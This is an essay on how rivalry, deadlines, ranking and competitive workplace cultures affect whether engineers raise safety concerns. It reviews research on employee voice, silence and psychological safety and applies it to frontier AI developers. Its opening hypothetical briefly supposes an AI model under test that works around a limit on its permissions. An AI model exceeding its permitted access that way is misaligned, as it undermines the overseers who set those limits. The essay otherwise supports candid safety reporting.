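# How internal cultures of winning shape engineers' willingness to escalate safety concerns

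## Speaking up, silence and cultures of winning: the terms

The people who build and test a technology are often the first to see that it could do harm. Whether they tell anyone who can act depends partly on their organisation, particularly on how much it cares about beating rivals, meeting deadlines and being first. Psychologists and management scholars have studied speaking up at work for decades, in hospitals, cockpits, factories and offices. The same question now arises at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They compete closely with one another and rely heavily on their own staff to find out what a new model may do wrong.

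Suppose an engineer at one of these companies is testing a model due for release in nine days. In a handful of test runs, the model has worked around a limit on its permissions, and the engineer doubts that anyone understands why. Everyone in the office expects a rival to launch a similar model the same week. The engineer can say nothing, hint at the problem, perhaps by asking in a meeting whether the team is happy with the test coverage, or tell their manager plainly. If the manager does nothing, the engineer can go to the head of safety or the board, or outside the company to a regulator or a journalist. They can also resign.

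### Voice, silence, escalation and exit

Voice means telling someone with power to act about a problem, a doubt or an idea at work. *Speaking Up in Groups*, a study of engineers at a chemical company by Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar, adds that voice is discretionary and that the speaker means to improve how the organisation works. Engineers' reports are not always discretionary, since reporting faults is often part of their job. A tester has to file a required result, but can choose whether to speak up when the result is ambiguous, or when the tester thinks it should stop the release and nobody else seems to agree.

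Silence means knowingly holding back a concern that one could have raised, so an engineer who never noticed a fault is not being silent. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi and colleagues, 2025) quotes an older definition by Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos, in which a silent employee withholds the concern from people who seem able to put it right. By that definition, an engineer who complains only to a friend is still silent.

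A hint falls somewhere between speaking up and silence. Noort, Reader and Gillespie use "safety voice" for speaking up to prevent accidents and physical harm (*Speaking up to prevent harm*, 2019), and "muted" safety voice for partly withholding such a concern (*The sounds of safety silence*, 2021). Hints cause trouble afterwards because two people can give honest but incompatible accounts of the same conversation. For example, an engineer may remember raising the problem when the manager remembers a question about test coverage.

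Escalation means taking a concern above the person or team that first received it, either inside the organisation (for example, to the board) or outside it (for example, to a regulator).

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with a firm or organisation can leave, for example by resigning, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving at once and so gives them a chance to use voice. In later reflections, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman conceded that his original comparison was biased against voice. It assumed that exit generally required no sacrifice unless loyalty was present, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. For an engineer, exit can easily be the harder choice, since resigning may mean giving up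 a salary, colleagues and shares in the company. Critics also pointed out that people can combine the two. An engineer can threaten to resign, or resign and publish the reasons, whereas one who leaves quietly takes the knowledge of the fault with them.

### Safety, impact and listening

Two beliefs bear most directly on the engineer's choice. One is psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members will not be punished or humiliated for speaking up. The organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson, who introduced the idea for teams, defined it in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as a shared belief that the team is safe for taking risks with other people. Because the belief attaches to a team, an engineer may feel safe among fellow testers but not in the launch meeting. People often stretch the term. Edmondson and Kerrissey (2025), in *What People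 Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*, stress that it does not mean being nice, getting one's way or having job security. An engineer can still have psychological safety when managers hear the case, disagree and launch anyway.

The other belief is perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change what happens. An engineer can feel safe raising a concern but expect it to have little effect, as in a company where anyone may object but releases go out on schedule regardless. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, link perceived impact more strongly to voice and psychological safety more strongly to silence. They treat voice and silence as separate behaviours rather than two ends of one scale. A person can do both, for example by raising five concerns in a month and withholding a sixth.

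Safety listening is how people respond when someone raises a safety concern with them. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in organizations*, found 36 terms and definitions for it in earlier research, most of them about the listener's motives, and proposed studying listeners' behaviour instead. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025) turns that proposal into a coding scheme built from conversations between flight crews and air traffic controllers before accidents and near misses. Listeners count as engaged if they act on a concern, decline it for a reason, ask questions about it or help to work out what is happening. Declining is included because some concerns are mistaken. Dismissing the speaker does not count as engagement, nor does "token listening", in which the listener agrees aloud and then does something else.

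One incident in that research shows how much can depend on the reply. An Air Canada crew had lined up by mistake to land on a taxiway where four aircraft were standing. The crew reported seeing "some lights on the runway", and the controller assured them, correctly, that the runway was clear. But the lights were on the taxiway, which the crew had taken for the runway, so their warning directed the controller to the wrong place. The controller called off the landing only after a United pilot on the ground, who had a better view, said outright that the plane was heading for the taxiway.

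### What makes up a culture of winning

A culture of winning is a set of shared norms and rewards that put beating rivals, meeting dates or being first above other aims. A culture defined this broadly is hard to measure, but an outsider can look for some of its parts.

A named rival is probably the easiest to find. Managers mention one competitor when they explain why a release cannot wait, and plans change when that competitor makes an announcement. Almost every project has a fixed date, so it is more useful to check whether the date moves or tests are cut when testing overruns. Ranking and pay appear in bonus formulas, promotion criteria and comparisons between teams. These can show whether an engineer who delays a launch for a good reason is ranked or paid below one who ships on time. An identity as the best or the first is harder to find. It appears in recruitment pages and leaders' speeches,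 and it can make a remark about a product sound like an insult to the group that built it.

"Culture of winning" is a much narrower term than "bad culture". People tend to call a culture bad after a disaster and then give that as the disaster's cause, which explains very little. An investigator can look for a named rival or a launch bonus before anything has gone wrong, and may well find both at a company with a good safety record. "Profit motive" also fits badly, because a monopoly can pursue profit with no rival to beat, and a government agency can race a foreign one without having shareholders. Profit can also favour caution, since a recall may cost more than a late launch. The parts of a culture of winning do not always occur together. For example, the positions of the planets fix the launch dates of some spacecraft, whatever any rival is doing.

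Wanting to win need not silence anyone. Psych Safety's *The Fearless Organization*, an online summary of Edmondson's 2018 book, contrasts playing to win with playing not to lose. Employees who keep quiet to protect themselves are playing not to lose. They secure a small, safe result and give up the larger gains that speaking up might have brought. A company that wants to be ahead in the long run has good reason to want to hear about faults early. How far the pressure to win pushes people towards either approach is an empirical question.

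### A rule for when people speak

Morrison and colleagues start from the view, common in this field, that people weigh the risks and benefits before they speak. A short inequality makes the weighing explicit. A person speaks if

p × h × H > q × C

Here h is the chance of harm as the person sees it, and H is how much that harm matters to them. Perceived impact is p, the chance that speaking up changes the decision. The chance of a penalty for speaking up is q, and C is the size of that penalty, measured on the same scale as H. Low psychological safety shows up as a high q, a high C or both. Every term is one person's belief or valuation, and any of them may be wrong.

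Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer puts the chance of serious harm at 0.2 and gives that harm a weight of 100. They think a warning has a 0.3 chance of changing the decision and a 0.25 chance of bringing a penalty, which they give a weight of 16. The expected gain from speaking is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6 and the expected penalty is 0.25 × 16 = 4, so the engineer speaks.

Now suppose the rival announces a launch date, and the engineer concludes that managers will hardly delay for anything. If p falls to 0.1 and nothing else changes, the gain drops to 2 while the cost stays at 4, so the engineer stays silent despite being no more afraid than before. If the company blames the silence on fear and introduces protections that halve q to 0.125, the cost falls to 2, which only equals the gain. At the original level of fear, the engineer needed a p above 0.2 to speak up, and the protections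 do not make a warning any more likely to work.

The inequality compares speaking with silence, but each choice on the engineer's list has its own p, q and C. Suppose a hint has only a 0.05 chance of changing the decision and a 0.05 chance of drawing the same penalty. Its expected gain is 1 and its expected penalty 0.8, so a hint is still just worthwhile when a plain warning no longer is. With these numbers, the rival's announcement would lead the engineer to give a vague warning instead of a clear one, and a manager might not notice any silence.

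Even without a rival, the balance may lean towards silence. Edmondson (2018) argues in *The Fearless Organization* that voice benefits the organisation or its customers, after a delay and with low certainty, whereas silence benefits the silent person immediately and with high certainty. H consists mostly of harm to other people, which counts only if the engineer cares about them, while C falls on the engineer alone.

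### Where competition can act

Competition can enter at four points: noticing the hazard, expecting an effect, fearing a penalty and being listened to.

Engineers have to notice a problem before they can decide whether to speak up about it. A shorter test period turns up fewer faults, and an engineer with no time to look into an odd result may never form a concern. Another engineer may have seen the same result ten times without harm and stopped worrying about it. This gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal, because nothing has yet gone wrong, is called normalisation of deviance. In the worked example, halving h to 0.1 cuts the gain from 6 to 3, which is enough to keep the engineer quiet. Protecting engineers from punishment does little to change this if they see little to report.

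The expected effect of speaking up can fall even when no one means to discourage warnings. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes managers who face short-term demands and lack the authority to act on what their staff tell them. These managers grow pessimistic about asking for ideas and stop doing it. Staff may then conclude, reasonably and perhaps correctly, that nothing they say will matter.

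Retaliation is any penalty imposed on someone for raising a concern. It includes dismissal, but also slighter penalties such as a poor rating, and ones that are hard to prove, such as colleagues no longer inviting the engineer to meetings. Rivalry could raise q, C or both if people come to treat a doubt as help for the other side. In the example, raising q from 0.25 to 0.4 lifts the cost to 6.4, just above the original gain. Pay can deter a warning even when nobody has threatened the engineer. If the engineer loses a bonus whenever the launch slips, they lose it precisely when the warning succeeds. Giving that bonus a weight of 10 reduces the gain to 0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3, below the original cost of 4.

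Whether an engineer is listened to depends on people who are usually working to the same deadline. A manager under that pressure may ask the engineer to prove that the release is unsafe, when ordinarily its sponsor would have to prove that it is safe. This is a reversed burden of proof, and with nine days left the engineer may be unable to meet it. CIRAS's *Building a listening culture*, drawing on research with recordings of incidents, reports that people spoke up less as events went on, especially once they could see that nobody was listening. In terms of the inequality, a poor response lowers p the next time, for the speaker and for anyone else who was in the room.

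### What the rule leaves out

Some people speak up even when the expected benefit is less than the cost. An engineer may feel a duty to give a warning whether or not it works, and that duty adds a separate amount to the left-hand side that does not shrink when p falls. If it is worth 3 to the engineer, it raises the total after the rival's announcement from 2 to 5, which exceeds the cost of 4, so the engineer speaks. Hirschman made a related point in the later reflections, that in some situations the cost of voice turns into a benefit and people come to want the effort of taking part.

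Loyalty could make an engineer more or less likely to speak up. It may keep them in the company and make them care more about its mistakes, or it may make a warning feel like a betrayal of colleagues who have worked every weekend for a month. Morrison and colleagues predicted that attachment to the group would lead people to speak up more mainly where members already believed that doing so was safe and worth the effort.

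Habit is the most awkward omission, because people acting from habit may not weigh the risks at all. Edmondson tells of a technician in an American factory who kept quiet about an idea for speeding up production because, he said, "I have kids in college." When pressed, he admitted that the company never fired anybody. He was following a rule of thumb that it is safer to say nothing, rather than estimating q. Edmondson and her colleague Jim Detert found several such rules at the company they studied, among them never to speak without solid data and never to embarrass the boss in front of others. Psych Safety's *Silenced by Fear*, a summary of research on fear at work, goes further and describes some silence as an automatic freeze that involves no conscious choice. In either case, a new policy may change the true odds of being punished or heard without changing people's behaviour, at least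 until they have seen someone else speak up and come to no harm.

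## What predicts whether employees speak up

In a 1996 study, Edmondson found higher rates of detected drug errors in hospital units whose staff gave better ratings to their nurse manager and colleagues, though she had expected units with good leaders and working relationships to make fewer errors. Psych Safety's summary of the study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, describes how trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two urban teaching hospitals. They read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff, and 159 of 289 people replied. Rates of detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Their correlation with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

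Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the well-led units were more willing to report their errors. The manager's coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors found only through voluntary reports, but at 0.31 with errors that the investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey answers nor the error counts, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates apart from one unit. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who was "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". In a more open unit, a nurse trusted colleagues "not to make me feel worse than I do already".

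### Why a low count of reports can mean silence

The number of errors that staff report is the number they make multiplied by the share they report. Suppose one hospital unit makes 20 errors in a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 10%. The first unit files 16 reports and the second files 4, so a hospital that judged safety by the number of reports would rate the second unit as safer, although it made twice as many errors. A company that cites its few internal safety reports as evidence of few problems could be making the same mistake.

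A large share of errors can go unreported. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on incident reporting, includes a survey of 251 nurses in seven Iranian hospitals. In that survey, 49% of the nurses had experienced an error, and 71% of those who had did not report it. *Barriers to reporting clinical errors in operating theatres and intensive care units* cites a study in Tehran in which nurses reported only a third of their errors.

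The obvious check is to count problems independently, as the investigators did with the charts, but even they could not find every error. Edmondson acknowledged that the study could not separate errors made from errors detected. The survey questions closest to the theory, on willingness to report and on whether mistakes were held against people, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.44 with the error rate, but with only eight units to compare, either could have arisen by chance. The idea that open units actually make fewer errors remained speculation.

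### Feeling safe in a team

In the 1999 study, Edmondson measured psychological safety directly, using statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". The survey covered 427 people in 51 teams at an American office-furniture manufacturer. Members of the same team tended to give similar answers, which supports treating psychological safety as a property of the team. Edmondson compared psychological safety with learning behaviour, which is broader than voice and includes asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors.

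Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in learning behaviour when team members rated both, and 35% when managers outside the team rated the behaviour. Much of the difference may come from asking the same people about both, since someone who is happy with a team is likely to rate it well on everything. Even the lower figure is substantial for research of this kind.

The behavior of two product development teams at the company may help explain the numbers. Members of one team talked to over a hundred customers and adjusted the project's goal as a result. Some members of the second team wanted to carry out management's assignment without questioning it because, a colleague said, they "were worried about getting their hands slapped". A manager who reviewed the second team's work thought the team had learned, but too slowly.

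Edmondson also expected people to speak more freely if they believed their team could make good use of what they said. Confidence in the team added almost nothing to what psychological safety already predicted about learning behaviour when members rated their own, but it did add something when outsiders rated it. Later research on perceived impact examined a similar idea and found clearer results.

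### What people keep back, and who else knows

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about what they did not tell their bosses. The participants were also part-time management students who worked in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four remembered feeling unable to raise an issue they thought important. The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 15 people mentioned. Fourteen mentioned problems with how the organisation worked, and eight mentioned ethics or fairness. One man at a non-profit said staff generally did not tell project directors about "holes in the research process".

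More people feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" (twelve) than feared losing a job or a promotion (nine). Eleven feared damaging a relationship, and ten thought speaking up would be futile. Milliken and colleagues suggest that a label could do lasting harm because coworkers stop trusting a supposed troublemaker and leave them out of discussions. Without information and help, that person then does worse work, which seems to confirm the label. The researchers describe this as speculative, but it would explain why a rule against dismissing people who raise concerns does not reassure everyone.

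Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uneasy about raising it. A problem can be widely known among staff and still not reach anyone with the power to fix it.

Insiya Hussain and colleagues proposed in a 2019 paper that the more employees who know about a problem, the less likely any one of them is to take it to a manager, because each can leave it to the others. They called this the voice bystander effect. It makes complete silence more likely only if each person's willingness to speak falls far enough. If n people decide independently and each speaks with probability s, the chance that nobody speaks is (1 − s)ⁿ. If only one engineer knows of a fault and has a 0.6 chance of reporting it, the chance of silence is 0.4. If five engineers know and each has a 0.3 chance of reporting it, the chance of silence falls to about 0.17, but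 if each has only a 0.1 chance, it rises to about 0.59. Real colleagues do not decide independently, and each may conclude from the others' silence that there is nothing to report.

The interviews do not show that people kept quiet because they expected someone else to speak up. Milliken and colleagues did not list that among their categories of reasons for silence. One woman at an internet consulting firm said that everybody knew there was a problem but did not think speaking up would make a difference. Asking one person to take charge of the concern would not remove that sense of futility.

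### What managers can change

Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at an American restaurant chain for *Leadership behavior and employee voice*. They found that speaking up was more consistently related to managers' openness, meaning behaviour that explicitly welcomes ideas and concerns, than to transformational leadership, a style that relies on inspiring people to change. The effects were modest. Psych Safety's summary of the research, *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, reports that leadership accounted for an extra 6% of the variation in speaking up among the restaurant crews. Among the shift managers, whom the researchers followed for ten months, it accounted for an extra 2% after allowing for how much each person spoke up at the start.

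Psychological safety seemed to account for much of the relationship between managers' openness and employees' speaking up, as one would expect if open managers make speaking up feel less risky. Detert and Burris thought their figures might be too low, because a restaurant worker who dislikes a manager can easily take the same skills to another restaurant. Openness might matter more to people whose skills tie them to one firm. Engineers could be in either position, since some know one company's product best and others are sought after by rival firms.

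A good immediate boss may not be enough to get employees to speak up. Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking up to higher-ups*, found that people who thought speaking up was risky or futile blamed leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their direct bosses. An engineer who trusts the team leader may still keep quiet because of a remark the chief executive once made. Getting on well with a leader doesn't always help either. MacMillan and colleagues (2020) found that employees who had a good relationship with their leader sent that leader less information about threats, the opposite of what the researchers expected. These employees may have had more to lose by bringing bad news, which would fit the fear of damaged relationships in the interviews.

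Higher-ranking employees in that research were more likely to put such warnings first, as were those who focused on preventing losses at work. Low rank can discourage people from speaking up because it makes them feel powerless. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan linked feeling powerless to silence. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, argue that leaders of health care teams can help lower-status members overcome this by inviting and appreciating their contributions.

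Some fears of speaking up are well founded. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, found that managers rated employees who spoke up in more challenging ways as worse performers and were less inclined to back their ideas. *Upward Communication*, the Institute for Public Relations' summary of the paper, defines challenging voice as trying to change an accepted policy or practice, and supportive voice as defending one. Asking to postpone a release that everyone has agreed on is challenging in this sense. The first of Burris's three studies, which covered 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, could not on its own rule out that weaker performers complain more. The other two were experiments, which are better suited to separating the effect of a challenge from the employee's actual performance.

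### Beliefs that people seldom test

In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, to examine the rules of thumb that keep people quiet. The blog From the pages, in *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists three rules from the research besides those about solid data and embarrassing the boss: the boss will take criticism of a procedure personally, employees must not go over the boss's head, and speaking up harms one's career. These beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other known influences could.

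Anyone who holds such a belief has little chance to find out that it is wrong, because an engineer who never goes over the manager's head never learns how the manager would have reacted. The engineer may not even be afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place".

The demand for solid data could be especially harmful in engineering, because engineers pride themselves on evidence and early signs of a fault are usually weak. An engineer who waits for proof before mentioning an odd test result is already assuming that danger must be proved, rather than safety, before any manager has asked for that.

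### Different causes for voice and silence

Sherf and colleagues combined the results of 162 papers to test their view that voice and silence are separate behaviours. More than 50,000 people had answered questions about voice, but only about 12,500 about silence. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between the two was −0.15, which means they share about 2% of their variation. How often people speak up is therefore a very poor guide to how much they hold back.

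The main predictors of voice and silence also differed. Perceived impact accounted for 67% of the variation in voice that the predictors could explain, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%. These percentages are shares of the explained variation, not of the total variation in how much people speak up or stay silent.

Sherf and colleagues link speaking up to the motivational system that moves people towards rewards, and silence to the one that makes them avoid threats. Warnings belong with the first system, even though they are meant to prevent harm, because the person giving one takes a personal risk to protect the group. Morrison's review of the field, as summarised by Psych Safety, found that pointing out problems made speakers more anxious, while proposing improvements made them prouder.

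In a second study, Sherf and colleagues surveyed people repeatedly over six months and found the same pattern. Perceived impact and psychological safety predicted later voice and silence, but voice and silence did not predict later beliefs about impact and safety. This counts against the idea that speaking up a lot makes people feel safe and influential. People may still learn from the responses they get. Good responses would strengthen these beliefs and bad ones would weaken them, so the effects could cancel out on average.

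At any given moment, an engineer either raises a particular concern or keeps quiet, so deciding whether to object to one release still means weighing both beliefs, as in the decision rule given earlier. Speaking up and keeping quiet are independent only when researchers add up many concerns over weeks or months. That independence matters more to a company that wants to know how candid its staff are, because a busy suggestion scheme is poor evidence that people are not hiding something serious. Protecting staff from punishment may draw out some of what they are hiding, but visible action on earlier concerns is more likely to make them speak up often.

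Silence also had the closer link to burnout, accounting for 92% of the variation in burnout that voice and silence together could explain. In the 2025 meta-analysis by Lainidi and colleagues, which covered 84 studies and 34,975 people, the overall correlation of burnout with more silence and less voice was 0.36. Holding back worries may exhaust people, but exhausted people may also lack the energy to raise them.

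Other factors besides these two beliefs help explain whether employees speak up. Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, found that speaking up was also related to personality, attitudes to the job and the organisation, emotions, leaders' behaviour and the wider setting. Some of these may work by changing what employees expect to happen when they speak up. Personality, at least, is hard for an employer to change.

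### Partial warnings

Most of this research relies on people's memories of whether they spoke up. Noort and colleagues instead staged a hazard and filmed what people did. They told 404 participants, nearly all students, that the study was about creativity. A research assistant asked each participant to make a footbridge from a plank and two chairs, then announced plans to walk across it. The plank could supposedly hold only 30 kg.

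Of the 392 participants with usable data, 309 said afterwards that the footbridge idea had concerned them. Only 155 of those, about half, raised a concern before the assistant crossed. Many of the others hinted. One participant asked whether the assistant weighed more than thirty kilos and advised against walking, while another said only "Oh but, are you? Okay. No, that's fine." Of the 187 people who said something, including some who reported no concern, 104 first did so only when the danger was imminent.

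The assistant had told some participants to keep their opinions to themselves, and that sharing them might reduce their £5 reward, and had invited others to speak freely. The invited group were less likely to stay silent when the assistant first proposed the bridge. They also used more words from lists the researchers had compiled to detect safety concerns, but this measure is weak. The lists include ordinary words such as "but", "you" and "okay", and scores on them correlated at 0.95 with the total number of words a person spoke, so the invitation may just have made people talk more. The figure for how many spoke up is more reliable because it comes from people reading transcripts of what each participant said.

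In *Safety Voice and Safety Listening During Aviation Accidents* (2021), the same three researchers analyzed transcripts of cockpit voice recordings from 172 accidents and found that crew members had raised safety concerns in all but two. In most of these accidents, then, how clearly and how early someone spoke and how the others responded mattered more than whether anyone spoke at all. Because every flight studied ended in an accident, the recordings cannot show how often a warning prevents one.

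### How far the findings carry

Questionnaires are a poor way to detect silence, since an employee who hides concerns at work may also hide them from a researcher. Managers can't report concerns that nobody told them about either. Employees and managers can also disagree about how much employees speak up, which is the subject of *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* by Burris, Detert and Romney. Many of the other findings are correlations, so a third factor such as skill or seniority could make people both feel safer and speak up more.

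Few of the participants were engineers. Much of the evidence comes from restaurant crews, nurses and students, though Morrison and colleagues studied chemical engineers. Anyone can see the danger of walking on a plank that will not bear their weight, but an engineer with a strange test result often does not know whether there is a danger, and has to persuade experts who may know more. That uncertainty probably makes it easier to stay silent, but these studies did not measure how much.

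More psychological safety does not always improve performance either. Edmondson warned in 1999 that learning behaviour takes time and could reduce efficiency in highly repetitive work with little need for improvement. Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli later reported in *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (2023) that performance on routine tasks fell when psychological safety was very high, though holding the group accountable for its work reduced the decline. Investigating unexplained behaviour in a new model is far from routine, but running the same checks before every release is closer to it and may require strict discipline as well as the freedom to object.

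## What rivalry, ranking and deadlines do to candour

The research described so far explains silence mainly by what people expect to happen if they speak. Competition could change those expectations, and how it does so may depend on who is competing. An engineer and their manager are on the same side in a race between two companies, so a warning may help them both. But if colleagues are competing for one promotion, the person who hears the warning may benefit if the speaker fails.

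### Racing another organisation

*Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes rivalry from ordinary competition. Competitors may not care who they are up against, but to a rival, beating one particular opponent matters more than the prize alone would explain. Rivalry tends to grow between opponents who resemble each other, meet repeatedly and have had close results. Frontier AI developers seem to meet all three conditions.

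The researchers first looked at 2,788 matches in Italy's top football league. Referees showed an average of 6.03 yellow cards when the two clubs came from the same city and 4.25 in other matches. The gap remained after they allowed for league positions, attendance and each referee's habits. Referees may be stricter in local derbies, so the researchers also ran three experiments.

In one study, 65 Ohio State University students could earn 80 cents instead of 40 by lying to a supposed student at another university. Half lied when the other student was from the University of Michigan, Ohio State's old rival, compared with 12% when the student was from Berkeley or Virginia. In another study, adults played a car dealership owner selling used equipment and could mislead the buyer about a competing offer. When the instructions described the buyer as a long-standing rival, 56% used some deception,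 compared with 33% when the buyer was a newcomer.

In the last experiment, people imagined making the same sale to someone they knew. Deception was most common towards a personal rival (47%). The difference between the rates for an ordinary competitor (25%) and an acquaintance (19%) could be due to chance. People were somewhat more willing to consider dubious bargaining tactics against a competitor than against an acquaintance, but a history of rivalry made more difference than competition alone.

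In both sales experiments, rivalry hardly affected how many people invented a figure for the other offer. But it increased vaguer deceptions, such as calling a poor offer "very good", from 8% to 28% in the first experiment. The equivalent in a launch report might be to call thin test coverage "strong".

Kilduff and colleagues traced the effect to a stronger focus on winning, which came from people's concern for their self-worth and status. But their participants deceived an opponent, whereas an engineer who hides a fault from a manager deceives their own side and may be helping the rival. Applying the findings to silence requires assuming that people who care more about winning than about how they win also become less willing to raise or hear bad news. The researchers had not tested rivalry between for-profit companies, and they cite a 1999 study by Charles Schwepker in which salespeople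 who saw their markets as more competitive were less inclined to behave unethically.

A rival might also affect candour by frightening people. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981 that threatened individuals, groups and organisations become rigid, taking in less information, leaving decisions to fewer people and falling back on familiar responses. If this threat rigidity hypothesis is right, a company that fears losing will be least open to warnings just when its staff are cutting corners.

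Rivals may not be threatening in that sense. Kilduff and colleagues found that people did not feel significantly more threatened by the thought of negotiating with a rival than with another competitor. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) reports an archival study and a laboratory experiment in which rivalry made people take more risks, whereas threat rigidity would make them more cautious. Rivalry did this partly by turning people's attention towards gains and away from losses.

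If rivalry makes managers take more risks, they may launch despite a doubt that would otherwise have stopped them. But raising a concern is also a risk, and Sherf and colleagues link speaking up to the motivation to pursue rewards, so rivalry could conceivably make engineers more willing to raise concerns too. Threat rigidity seems more relevant to a company that is running out of money or customers than to one in a close race.

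### Competing with colleagues

Under forced ranking, managers must place a fixed share of their staff in the bottom group, however well everyone has worked, so one person can rise only if another falls. In the earlier example, a warning had an expected gain of 6 and an expected penalty of 4 for the engineer. If the fault is in a colleague's work, a quiet word would let the colleague fix it and perhaps overtake the engineer in the ranking. If the engineer puts the chance of being overtaken at 0.3 and gives the lost rank a weight of 10, the expected penalty rises from 4 to 7. This exceeds the expected gain, so the engineer says nothing.

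Ranking need not silence everyone. An engineer ranked against a colleague could gain by reporting the colleague's fault to their shared manager rather than telling the colleague privately. On this reasoning, ranking would discourage people from admitting their own mistakes or helping others in private, but could encourage them to expose one another. A manager might receive many reports and still learn about most faults late, from someone with a reason to exaggerate.

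Research on appraisals gives this argument some indirect support. *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention* reports that earlier researchers linked silence to several management practices, including treating dissent as disloyalty in evaluations and promotions. *Weaponizing the Appraisal*, on a multinational company in Saudi Arabia, draws on earlier work to argue that managers destroy psychological safety when they use evaluations to coerce people. Both papers concern managers who punish disagreement, but a forced ranking could discourage candour even under a manager who welcomes it, because someone must still be ranked last.

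Colleagues can also compete over who seems toughest. *Work as a Masculinity Contest* (Berdahl, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) describes organisations where people compete at work to prove their manhood. Such a culture has four norms: show no weakness, display strength and stamina, put work first, and treat the workplace as dog-eat-dog. An engineer who says "I don't understand this result" breaks the norm against showing weakness, and one who asks for a weekend off before the launch probably breaks the norms of showing stamina and putting work first.

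Berdahl, Glick and Cooper (2018), in *How Masculinity Contests Undermine Organizations, and What to Do About It*, report that organisations with more of a masculinity contest culture tend to have lower psychological safety and leaders who bully others to protect their own egos. These are associations, so the bullying may account for much of the lower psychological safety.

DiMuccio and Sattari (2022), in *How organizations can encourage men to interrupt sexism*, measured the same four norms under the name "combative culture". They also measured a form of silence by asking 1,007 men in the United States how likely they would be to do nothing about a sexist remark at work. The correlation between a combative culture and doing nothing was 0.63, so the two shared about 40% of their variation. A separate survey of 317 men gave a correlation of 0.54.

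The link between combative workplaces and doing nothing was stronger among men who worried about not being manly enough. Among these men, the odds of being likely to do nothing were about 12 times as high in highly combative workplaces as in less combative ones. Among men who worried less about this, the odds were 4 times as high. This fits the idea that people in combative workplaces keep quiet because the culture makes them afraid to look weak.

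Correlations of this size are unusual in research on speaking up. As in Edmondson's survey of teams, the same people answered both sets of questions, which may have inflated the correlation. The men were also predicting what they would do. Objecting to a sexist remark means confronting a colleague about their conduct, whereas an engineer can raise an odd test result without accusing anyone.

### Narrow goals and hidden faults

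Engineers encounter a culture of winning most often through deadlines and targets. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2013) report that hundreds of studies have shown that specific, challenging goals can improve performance, but argue that managers prescribe them too freely. The side effects they identify include neglect of whatever the goal leaves out, distorted attitudes to risk, more unethical behaviour and less learning.

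Neglect and dishonesty would affect safety warnings differently. An engineer whose only goal is to finish 200 tests by Friday may not look into a strange result in test 43, and so never has a concern to report. Another may understand the result but leave it out of the summary because investigating it would mean missing the deadline.

*The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) examines the second kind of behaviour, using fieldwork at engineering firms and a computer simulation. Many firms had begun to overlap the stages of a project, such as design and prototyping, to beat competitors to market. Projects often reached about 90% completion on schedule and then stalled. One chip project at a leading semiconductor maker took 69 weeks instead of the planned 39.

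Engineers and managers contributed to the trouble by knowingly hiding faults. At a large defence contractor, people called the weekly meeting of team leaders "the liars' club" because everyone there hid that their part was behind schedule. Each hoped that someone else would admit to a delay first, which would move the deadline for all of them. A manager at a car maker described a rule among engineers: "don't tell someone you have a problem unless you have the solution". Another said that missing the product launch was the only thing "they shoot you for".

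Perlow, a management scholar who has studied silence, saw something similar at a large technology company. In an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *The trouble with silence at work*, Perlow described weekly project meetings where people felt pressure to present slides about how well they were doing. They complained bitterly to each other about the time this took, but never dared tell the project manager.

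Ford and Sterman simulated the chip project twice, first with staff in the early stages hiding none of the faults they found, then with staff hiding all of them. Full concealment made progress look faster for most of the original schedule but delayed the finish by 15 weeks. Total work rose from 134% to 200% of the original scope because engineers had to redo more of it when the faults emerged. The share of work released with errors rose from less than 1% to 6.8%.

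Concealment also cancelled much of the time saved by overlapping the stages. Overlapping them by a further 50% saved almost 30 weeks when nobody hid faults, but only 11 when everybody did. These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions. The simulation shows how concealment would affect a project, but the evidence that deadlines cause concealment comes from the fieldwork.

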